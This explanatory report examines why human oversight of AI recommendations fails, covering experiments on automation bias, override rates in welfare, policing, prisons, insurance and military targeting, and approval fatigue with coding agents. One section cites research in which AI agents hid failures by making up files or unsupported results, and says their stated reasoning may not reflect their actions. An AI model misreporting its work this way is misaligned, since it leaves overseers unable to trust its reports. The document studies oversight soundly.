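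An overseer may also check the case properly, reach the right answer and then abandon it because the AI disagrees. The caseworker reads the payslip, concludes that the claimant is eligible, sees that the AI's answer is "refuse" and decides that he must have misunderstood the rules. Something similar may have happened to the food-stamp caseworkers, though they had no documents to open. Gosciak and colleagues think these caseworkers may have lacked the confidence to override the chatbot even when they would have answered correctly alone.

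### Physicians and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, examined what happens when a system that people have reason to trust begins to fail. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 people with more experience. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its answers so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

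Half of the participants saw the AI's classification before they heard the recording. The others first gave their own classification and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's and could change their answer.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. From the second block onwards, participants did better than the AI, so they rejected some of its mistakes. But they did worse than the judge-first group had done before seeing the AI's answers. That group's unaided accuracy did not decline, so the recordings had not become harder. After the experiment, only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% reported it when asked about changes in the system.

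Judging first did not help. The two groups were about equally accurate over the whole experiment, and the judge-first group did worse in the last block, at 52% against 65%. The AI was wrong every time in that block, so people who had just recorded their own answer still ended up agreeing with a wrong one on nearly half of the recordings. The gap between the groups is much less certain than the overall decline. Statistical tests showed that the groups' accuracy changed differently across the blocks, but each group had 24 people and scores varied widely. The 13-point gap in the last block has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so judging first may have made no difference.

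Participants seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. By the third block, the judge-first group was clearly less confident in its initial classifications, although these were no less accurate. Trust in the AI was not clearly lower until the fourth block, when it still averaged 3.03 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues offer this interpretation tentatively, suggesting that the advertised 96% may have led physicians to question their own judgement.

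A little arithmetic shows why that could happen to a sensible person. Let $h$ be the physician's own accuracy and $a$ the accuracy she believes the AI has. If the two make mistakes independently on a yes/no question, then when they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

$$\frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h)+(1-a)h}$$

If the overseer's accuracy is 80% ($h=0.8$) and the AI's is 96% ($a=0.96$), the AI is right in about 86% of their disagreements, so she should usually give way. If the AI's true accuracy has dropped to 50%, it is right in only 20% of them, and giving way will usually turn a right answer into a wrong one. She can't tell which situation she is in by recording her own answer before seeing the AI's.

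The overseer might be able to tell whether the AI is reliable by counting how often she disagrees with it. She should expect to disagree on about two recordings in ten with an AI that is right 96% of the time, and on about eight in ten with one that is always wrong. Participants who judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer produced the information needed for this count, but the published procedure includes no step that showed them a running count or told them whether they had been right. Even with such evidence, people may find it hard to use. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, though its participants did not know whether anyone had validated the system and may have assumed that someone had.

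The heart-sound experiment has other limits. Participants had no patient to examine and little clinical information. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture made from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. The judge-first group's unaided accuracy held up despite the mismatch, which suggests that wrong advice was the main cause of the lost accuracy, but Schlicker and colleagues say they cannot separate the two causes conclusively. A real malfunction might also come and go, or affect only some patients, which would probably make it harder to notice.

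### When thinking first helps

Two larger experiments had better results with cognitive forcing. In one, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 online workers saw photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise that ingredient in the photograph.

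Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, 27% of the time across the three designs that delayed the suggestion, and 49% of the time if they had no AI. Delaying the suggestion reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%, so it prevented only part of the harm.

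*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested judging first more directly. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations agreed with a panel of experts, and half contained a plausible mistake. For example, the AI inferred that a quiet student was not engaged, although the scenario mentioned her notes and completed work. When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first chose the experts' plan and reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. They also copied the whole misleading answer less often (25.8% against 46.8%). When the advice was good, the groups were about equally accurate (65.2% and 66.2%), but the experiment was too imprecise to rule out that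 judging first slightly reduces accuracy.

| | Meals | Teaching plans | Heart sounds, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | Online workers | 148 trainee teachers | 48 physicians and final-year students |
| What came with the AI's answer | Its list of ingredients and an explanation | A written recommendation | No new evidence |
| How often the AI was right | 75% | 50% | 0%, after 90%, 60% and 50% |
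| Correct despite wrong AI, answer shown first | 8% | 37% | 65% |
| Correct despite wrong AI, thinking first | 27% | 54% | 52% |

The difference may come from whether people could check the AI's answer against something. Someone who has noticed rice on the plate and then reads a list of ingredients without rice can see that the AI is wrong. A trainee can reread the scenario and find the student's notes. A physician who thinks she has heard a murmur and then reads "normal" learns only that the AI's answer differs from hers. She can replay the recording, but if she is unsure of her hearing, she may still not know which answer is right. The AI's advertised accuracy of 96% gives her another reason to defer to it.

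The positive results also have weaknesses. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among their three forcing designs, so the benefit was not specific to judging first. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing did not significantly reduce agreement with wrong suggestions, and accuracy across all the questions was no better than with a simple explanation. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, and participants gave their least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Yan did not preregister the analysis, and an office would not knowingly buy a system that is wrong half the time. It is reasonable to expect judging first to help an overseer use evidence already in the file, but not to help one who lacks such evidence or does not trust what it shows.

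### A simulated welfare office

These experiments were short, but a caseworker may use the same system for years. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* (2026) simulates repeated welfare-eligibility reviews to study what it calls the optimisation trap, in which early advice, compressed information and workload reduce real review while formal authority stays the same. In the simulation, showing the recommendation before the reviewer had formed a provisional assessment lowered the error-correction rate in routine cases by 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points.

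The reviewers were four open-source language models, not people. They made 16,070 decisions over 120 simulated working days, while separate equations tracked their attention and trust. The range from 16.7 to 43.1 therefore reflects differences between the four models, and any finding about fading attention depends partly on how the simulation's designers wrote the equations. The paper warns against treating the results as estimates of human behaviour.

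The simulation suggests an effect that an office could test on its staff. When the simulated reviewers saw the advice first, the more accurate it was on routine cases, the more they relied on it in unusual ones. This did not happen when they assessed the case first. If people behave the same way, a system that handles salaried workers very well could make caseworkers less careful with someone who earns irregular amounts from delivery apps. Changing how the simulated reviewers spread their attention did not reliably improve decisions for such applicants, or for those with missing documents.

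### Explanations and the cost of checking them

A system could explain its answer so that the overseer can see when its reasoning is wrong. Many experiments have tested this idea, mostly with disappointing results. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which explanations, even ones written by people, tended to make participants follow both correct and incorrect advice more often. People may take an explanation as a general sign of competence without examining it in detail. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues is consistent with this.

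Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the explanations in the earlier experiments took too much work to check. In one type of task, people answered questions about a text, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the text. They had little reason to read either if they could just accept the AI's answer.

This argument can be written as a simple condition. Let $c_{\text{check}}$ be the effort of checking the AI's answer with its explanation, $c_{\text{task}}$ the effort of doing the task alone, $e$ the chance that the AI is wrong, and $L$ what a missed error costs the person doing the review. If either method would reveal every error, the person has reason to use the explanation when

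$$c_{\text{check}} < c_{\text{task}} \quad\text{and}\quad c_{\text{check}} < eL$$

Suppose reading a benefits file takes 20 minutes, the system is wrong 10% of the time, and the caseworker would spend up to 15 minutes to avoid a mistake. Checking is then worth $eL$ = 1.5 minutes of his time. If the explanation is "income above limit", he won't verify it, because he would have to read the file. He will check an explanation that gives the date of the wage record and a link to the latest payslip, since that takes only a minute. If the system improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, $eL$ falls to 18 seconds, and he has no reason to spend even that minute. $L$ here is the harm of a mistake to the caseworker, which may be far smaller than the harm to the claimant.

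Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. In harder ones, where checking the explanation saved more work, explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced overreliance further, and so did larger payments for correct answers. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because anyone can trace a path and see whether it goes through a wall. An explanation of a risk score may not give a caseworker anything to check so directly.

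### Searching for evidence after seeing the answer

Getting people to do more research may not be enough either, because they may interpret what they find in the AI's favour. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied it in people checking a language model that they knew was usually, but not always, right.

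In the first study, 192 participants each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of the constructed language Lojban. They first gave an answer and the probability that it was right, then questioned the model GPT-3.5 and could revise their answer. The model's initial answer was right on three of the four questions. Half the participants also read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers.

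People moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though not as far as when it was right. The average shift would have taken someone who was 50% confident in the model's answer to about 82% when the model was right and about 69% when it was wrong. Arguments for both sides reduced this shift. Participants who read them were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall, and their stated probabilities were less reliable. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the analysis of cases in which the model was wrong, so the gain in accuracy there needs confirmation.

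In the second study, 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by the same model. The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and people who did not were right 74% of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain this, because they spent far longer on each question than most caseworkers could.

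Some participants did expose the model's mistakes. In 72 conversations from the first study, the participant was right after the model's initial answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had drawn contradictions out of the model, pieced together the right answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. This method may work less well with newer models, which can be wrong without contradicting themselves. A caseworker would be better off consulting a document that the model did not write.

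### Direct answers and later mistakes

The form of help may also affect how well people notice errors later. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave instructions, answers or both. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an article for policymakers, summarises what appears to be the same research. People who received direct answers came to rely on the chatbot more over time. When it later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

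The article gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how large or lasting the effect was. If it holds for benefits work, a trial in which the software is nearly always right could make the office look efficient while making its staff more likely to miss the first serious error. The office could test for this by adding a few known errors on the first day and again after several weeks. For part of their work, it could also have the software show caseworkers which document to examine instead of what to decide.

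### Which changes have support

Having overseers judge a case before they see the AI's answer has the most direct experimental support, provided the file contains information that can settle the question. This takes time, so an office might want to require it only when the system proposes a refusal. But then overseers could tell from the request that the system had recommended refusal. The office would have to choose files at random, or by something already visible in the application, such as a recent job loss.

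Showing people evidence they can check quickly also has support, though mainly from experiments with mazes. In a benefits office, this evidence could be a dated wage record with a link to the payslip. Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the exact rule behind a chatbot's answer and are testing whether this makes caseworkers more accurate. Where no such document exists, showing arguments for both answers is worth trying. General explanations and displays of the AI's confidence seem less likely to help much. In the meal experiment, one of the simple designs showed a confidence percentage whenever the AI was uncertain, but people did no better with it than with the explanation alone. Warnings about a chatbot's limitations may also make people distrust its correct answers.

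An individual overseer may still fail to notice that a whole system is getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor for this, and overseers' recorded first judgements would be useful data for doing so. Suppose caseworkers are right 80% of the time on their own and the system 90%, with independent mistakes on yes/no decisions. They will disagree on about 52 of every 200 files. If the system's accuracy drops to 60%, they will disagree on about 88, and an analyst would notice the rise even if every caseworker blamed himself for the disagreements. The rise could also mean that the claims had become harder or the caseworkers less accurate, so the office would then need to have a sample of files checked independently.

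## Time, workload and the cost of disagreeing

Checking a sample of files independently takes staff time, as do most of the safeguards described so far. Suppose the caseworker in the welfare office has 420 minutes a day for files. Approving a recommendation unread takes him 1 minute and a real check takes 20. If $N$ files arrive and he has to clear them all by the evening, the number he can check is

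$$n=\frac{420-N}{20-1}$$

| Files per day | Files he can check | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 21 | 100% |
| 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 60 | 19 | 32% |
| 120 | 16 | 13% |

If he can't tell in advance which files are wrong, he can expect to catch no larger a share of the errors than the share of files he checks. With 60 files a day, he will miss about two-thirds of the system's errors even if his checks are perfect. He could instead spend 7 minutes on every file, which may be enough to notice that a payslip is missing but not to get hold of it.

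When a caseworker finds an error, the file takes even longer. If writing up an override takes another 20 minutes, each correction uses time the caseworker needs to check another file. A manager who counts only closed files will think a careful caseworker is slow.

### What an override costs the overseer

Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior approves proposals because she lacks the time to inform herself. A caseworker may also approve a recommendation he has checked and believes to be wrong, if the office's rules make disagreeing expensive. Let $q$ be the probability, in his view, that the recommendation is wrong, and $k$ the extra work of an override. Let $B_o$ be the trouble he expects if he overrides and turns out to be mistaken, and $B_a$ the trouble if he approves and the system turns out to be mistaken. If he considers only his own interests, he overrides when

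$$q > \frac{B_o+k}{B_o+B_a}$$

The table measures all the costs in minutes of his time.

| Office rules | $B_o$ | $B_a$ | $k$ | How sure he must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, no form | 40 | 40 | 0 | 50% |
| Equal blame, a form for overrides | 40 | 40 | 15 | 69% |
| More blame for overriding, no form | 60 | 20 | 0 | 75% |
| More blame for overriding, and a form | 60 | 20 | 15 | 94% |

If the form in the last row took 25 minutes instead of 15, he would never override, however sure he was. A caseworker who cares about the claimant will override more readily than this, but he will be worse off for it.

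A written reason for an override helps the claimant and anyone who later audits the file, so abolishing the form may be a mistake. The office could instead select some files at random before the caseworker decides, and ask for a reason of the same length in those files whether the caseworker agrees or disagrees with the AI's recommendation.

It is unknown whether caseworkers who use Avola, the Dutch welfare tool, face such pressures. A legal adviser from a civil society organisation told de Troya and colleagues that the city's register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. The adviser suggested that caseworkers might be short of time and might have to justify each deviation in a report that quality-assurance staff then check. This was conjecture, and the study included no caseworkers who could confirm it.

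The city's documents give more detail on the consequences of approving a mistake. Asked in its assessment of the tool's effects on fundamental rights which error measures it used, the city answered that errors happen but are so marginal that no number can be attached to them. Complaints go back to the caseworker responsible for the case, and de Troya and colleagues warn that the city may never add them up to look for patterns. If an office reviews every deviation but does not count errors, its staff can expect more questions about a bad override than about a bad approval.

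### Who may disagree at a bank

Some institutions save time by giving only certain staff the power to disagree. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study by the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes how German banks combine staff with automated scoring. Most of the systems use fixed if-then rules, not machine learning. A credit agency's score feeds into the bank's traffic-light model, where green means approval, red means rejection and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst. Front-desk staff talk to the customer and can see the scores, but they have no authority to decide green or red cases.

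Reviewing only the yellow applications gives the analysts more time for each one. If they have 50 hours for 1,000 applications, they can spend 3 minutes on each, but if only 150 are yellow, they can spend 20 minutes on each of those. However, an applicant whose income has temporarily dropped may get a red light, and the person who hears her explanation at the front desk can't act on it.

An adviser who dealt with parents on parental leave told the researchers that he would never have thought the bank could offer them a mortgage. He then spoke to a caseworker, who said the situation was understandable and told him to process the application manually. The parents got this exception because their adviser asked. HIIG also found that nobody had a complete overview of the process and that some employees did not know whether their system was rule-based or AI. These employees may not know which rejections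 to question. The published summary gives no override rates or review times, so it does not show how often customers in this position get a second review.

### Override rates and review times in public use

Figures from a few organisations have become public, usually through journalists or campaigners. In Spain, police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. The New York Times gave about the same figure in July 2024, citing officials. The officials said they train officers to overrule the score when the evidence justifies it.

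Catalonia's prisons use an algorithm called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates are likely to reoffend, and the assessment can affect leave and parole. La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff departed from the algorithm's result in 3.2% of cases. The Catalan authorities describe the tool as support for professionals, who remain responsible for the assessment.

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The labour ministry maintained that the computer only advised and that the counsellor decided. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015) reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* that counsellors changed the computer's profile in 0.58% of cases. Accounts of the system's use give several reasons why they rarely did so, including a lack of time, fear of repercussions from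 superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. The government abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal found fault with its legal basis.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had first picked out claims in which the diagnosis did not match the treatments Cigna would pay for. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that the program speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that the review does not deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment.

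At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full-time for the two months. The doctors may have reviewed a few claims carefully and signed the rest in bulk, but with an average of 1.2 seconds, most claims could not have had a medical review. Cigna could argue that a mismatch between two codes needs no medical judgement, but then the doctor's signature adds nothing to the program's decision.

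The most serious allegation concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that staff often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the officers, an internal check had already found the system wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts therefore disagree about what the system was as well as how officers used it. Under either account, confirming that a target was a man could not reveal most errors, because a man wrongly marked as a militant would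 pass the check.

### What a low override rate can prove

A low override rate is compatible with careful review of an accurate system, as the example of Anna and Ben showed. It can still prove something when there is an estimate of how often the system is wrong. Overseers cannot correct more errors than they make overrides. If they change a share $o$ of the recommendations and a share $\varepsilon$ of the recommendations are wrong, the share of errors they catch is

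$$c \le \frac{o}{\varepsilon}$$

| System | Recommendations changed | Most errors staff could catch if 10% were wrong | Most if 1% were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| RisCanvi | 3.2% | 32% | 100% |
| Polish profiling | 0.58% | 6% | 58% |

The Polish counsellors could have corrected every mistake only if at least 99.4% of the profiles were right to begin with. Such accuracy is hard to believe for a short questionnaire that assigned people to one of three groups, though nobody has published an independent recount of the files. For the two Spanish systems, the limit is consistent with anything from poor to perfect review.

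Errors are also harder to define for a risk score. If a prisoner rated high-risk never reoffends, the rating was not necessarily wrong, because some high-risk people will not reoffend. The error rate would have to come from a second assessment made without the score. Short review times are easier to interpret, since a reviewer who spent less time than a document takes to read cannot have read all of it. A long review time proves little, because the file may have been open while the reviewer was doing something else.

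### Targeting tempo

Armies have another reason to hurry, because targets move. Emelia Probasco reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, and that about 20 people using the Maven system could do targeting work that had needed about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If those 20 people shared 1,000 decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Some decisions would be to drop a target, and software could do much of the preparation, but 72 seconds is not enough to order a new satellite image and compare it with the old one.

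The Pentagon says people decide on every strike. The 2023 version of its directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase sets no minimum time for the judgment. The move from approving strikes to monitoring them, anticipated in the April 2026 targeting doctrine, would matter most when staff don't have time to check every strike. Suppose software proposes 100 strikes in an hour and the staff can properly check 50. If every strike needs approval and officers refuse to approve any they have not checked, 50 strikes wait. If officers only monitor, all 100 go ahead, half of them unchecked.

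Officers who are struggling to keep up may have reason to approve proposals unread, because the consequences of losing a target can come much sooner than those of a mistaken strike. A commander who waits and loses a target may have to explain it the same day, but the official findings on the Minab school strike were still unpublished after seven months. The possibility of being held responsible years later, if at all, gives officers little reason to slow down in the first hours of a war.

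### An overseer of many actions

The systems discussed so far mostly make one recommendation per case, but an AI agent takes a series of actions, and its overseer may have to approve many of them. A software agent may need permission to run a command, install a package or delete a file, and its user has to decide each time while trying to do their own work.

Even a very good overseer will let something through if there are enough requests. If she catches a share $c$ of harmful requests and the agent makes $m$ of them independently, the probability that at least one gets past her is

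$$1-c^m$$

An overseer who catches 90% has a 41% chance of missing at least one out of five, and an 88% chance with twenty.

Actual users probably catch far fewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. The company therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

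Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check of its own, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had no code of their own to lose. People who reach their fiftieth request may be the ones who click fastest, in which case the drop from 17% to 5% exaggerates the effect of fatigue. But even if people were three times as careful with their own code, they would approve more than half of such commands.

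Users also bypass the requests altogether. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and for nearly all of these users the rule was broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

People may be adapting sensibly instead of giving up. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an earlier Anthropic study, which found that experienced users let the agent proceed without asking more often but also interrupted it more often. They had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider a similar objection, that people will get used to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search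 engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks its user to authorise actions and keep track of a plan already under way. The increase in interruptions doesn't settle whether users are adapting sensibly, because it shows that they notice some problems but not how many they miss.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans and commands differ, and a user may reject a good plan because she has changed her mind about what she wants. But she probably has an opinion about the plan, whereas judging one command out of a hundred requires her to remember what the other ninety-nine did. If so, an office would get more real decisions from its staff by asking them fewer, larger questions.

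### When the agent's report is the evidence

Approving a plan protects people only if the agent follows it. If the welfare office replaced its scoring system with an agent that requests records, writes to employers and drafts decisions, the agent might propose to refuse a claim and report that the employer had confirmed the claimant's wage. The caseworker could check a wage record against a payslip, but he would also need to know whether the agent wrote to the employer and what the employer replied. He could not verify either from the agent's report alone.

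An agent's description of its own work can be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which agents that could not complete a task hid the failure by giving unsupported results, substituting other sources for unavailable ones or making up files. It also cites evidence that an agent's written reasoning does not always reflect what drove its actions.

The paper mainly argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. It also argues that fatigue could make training on approvals riskier. Tired users approve confident summaries and simple plans, so later versions of the agent produce more of them, which are even easier to approve unread. The paper presents this loop as a risk but doesn't measure it in a deployed agent. Developers can look for it by checking whether an agent's reports become smoother and easier to skim as its users become less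 attentive.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) examines how experienced users manage oversight, through interviews with 17 software developers who all used agents at least weekly for professional work. Their oversight took four forms: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. They put more effort into planning, partly to reduce the amount of review needed later. They often broke a job into small pieces so that each change was easy to test.

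Many developers relied on shortcuts when they reviewed results. They assumed the agent had followed the agreed plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar to them. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code looked legitimate.

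These shortcuts save a lot of work, but some are better than others. A test that a person wrote before the agent started is evidence from outside the agent, but a test the agent wrote for its own code may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. One participant found agreement between two agents reassuring, but that agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks if both learned from similar data.

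Not everyone relied on shortcuts. One participant working on a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Others let the agent work freely on prototypes they meant to throw away. The participants matched their effort to the stakes without anyone telling them how. Dhanorkar and colleagues all worked at Microsoft when they did the study, as did 12 of the participants, and they held the interviews in July and August 2025. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made live monitoring easier to skip. Agents now work for much longer at a stretch, so not watching them may have become riskier.

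### Code review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It is the longest record of what happens to reviewers when AI multiplies their work. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed code changes per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month, and by then about 90% of proposed changes were labelled as AI-written.

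The number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

| For every 100 changes at the start | Start | April 2026 |
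|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Changes with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Changes no human reviewed | 11 | 99 |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, so the reviewers had not become lazy, but the number that he or she approved without comment roughly doubled. Written comments grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, so most of the extra changes went through without a written comment. Automated review tools covered many of these, and the share of all changes they reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

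This may not have done any harm. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. A silent approval may also follow a careful reading. If the automated reviewers are good, the company may have lost little by using human attention on a smaller share of its code. However, this is only one company, and its AI budgets are unusually generous. It succeeded by the measure management had chosen, completed changes per engineer, but that measure did not show the change in review.

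For a welfare office, this means that a productivity target for the people who prepare decisions also sets the workload of the people who check them. The office may also be slower than a software team to notice and fix any harm, because a wrongful refusal can go unnoticed more easily than a program crash.

### Sampling, risk-based review and protected time

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and reviewing actions in batches. It also proposes that institutions relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Evidence of reliability has to come from something other than the approvals, because a 97% approval rate would look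 excellent even though most testers in the experiment approved a dangerous command.

Risk-based review can fit into the caseworker's day. Suppose the system recommends refusal in 15 of his 60 files. If he spends 20 minutes checking each of those and clicks through the rest, he has about 75 minutes left, enough to check three or four approvals at random. Every claimant facing refusal then gets a real review, and the office needs no extra staff. The weakness is that the system's recommendations largely determine which files he checks. If it recommends paying a claimant too little, her file counts as an approval and will probably go through unread. The banks' traffic lights have the same weakness, and even their red cases may get no review.

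Random sampling covers files that nobody suspects. If the office checks a share $s$ of all files thoroughly and the same fault affects $m$ of them, the probability of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-s)^m$$

With a 5% sample, the office has a 92% chance of finding a fault that affects 50 people, but only a 5% chance of finding one that affects a single person. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that wage records are out of date, but it rarely protects a claimant with an unusual problem. Finding a shared fault helps all 50 people only if the office also reopens the files it did not sample.

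*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists measures for reviewers, including breaks, task rotation, and shifts for long-running jobs. It recommends removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing overseers who do not benefit from an approval. An office can also plant known errors and give a reviewer who misses them a rest or a different task. The paper warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could turn into performance ratings. Reviewers would then have a reason to look for planted errors instead of real ones. Similarly, reviewers can satisfy a minimum review time by waiting.

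Protected time means a manager counts a 20-minute check as work done, whether or not it leads to an override. At that rate, one caseworker can check 21 files a day, so an office that receives 60 a day needs three caseworkers to check them all. An office with only one caseworker can still check every proposed refusal and tell claimants that it approves most other recommendations without a full review.

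## Expertise, training and loss of skill

Even 20 protected minutes help a claimant only if the caseworker can recognise a wrong recommendation. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to assign oversight to competent people, but competence can mean several things here. The caseworker may know the subject, including the benefit rules and how people's incomes change. He may know how this particular system fails, for example that its wage records run months behind. Or he may know when to trust his own judgement over the system's recommendation. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a veteran caseworker may not know that the wage records are out of date.

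Knowing which kinds of cases a system gets wrong can help an overseer more than knowing its overall error rate. Suppose the caseworker alone is right in 85% of files of every kind. The system is right in 96% of ordinary files but only 60% of files with a recent job loss, which make up a tenth of the total. If the caseworker's mistakes are independent of the system's, the formula used earlier for a physician who disagrees with an AI gives these results.

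| Files | System's accuracy | Chance that the system is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 81% |
| Recent job loss | 60% | 21% |
| All together | 92% | 68% |

If the overseer knows only the overall accuracy, he will conclude that the system is right in about two out of three disagreements and will defer to it every time. In files with a recent job loss, he will abandon a right answer in nearly four out of five disagreements.

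### Experience and wrong advice

Long experience gives an overseer some protection against wrong advice, as the full results of the mammogram experiment mentioned earlier show. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a rating that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had prepared. The researchers made the first 10 ratings correct so that the radiologists would trust the system, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

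| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though they still got more than half of the images wrong. A hospital with a reliable system could therefore replace its experts with beginners and see almost no change in its results until the system started giving wrong suggestions.

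The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, not AI with no AI, so part of each gap exists because right suggestions helped radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

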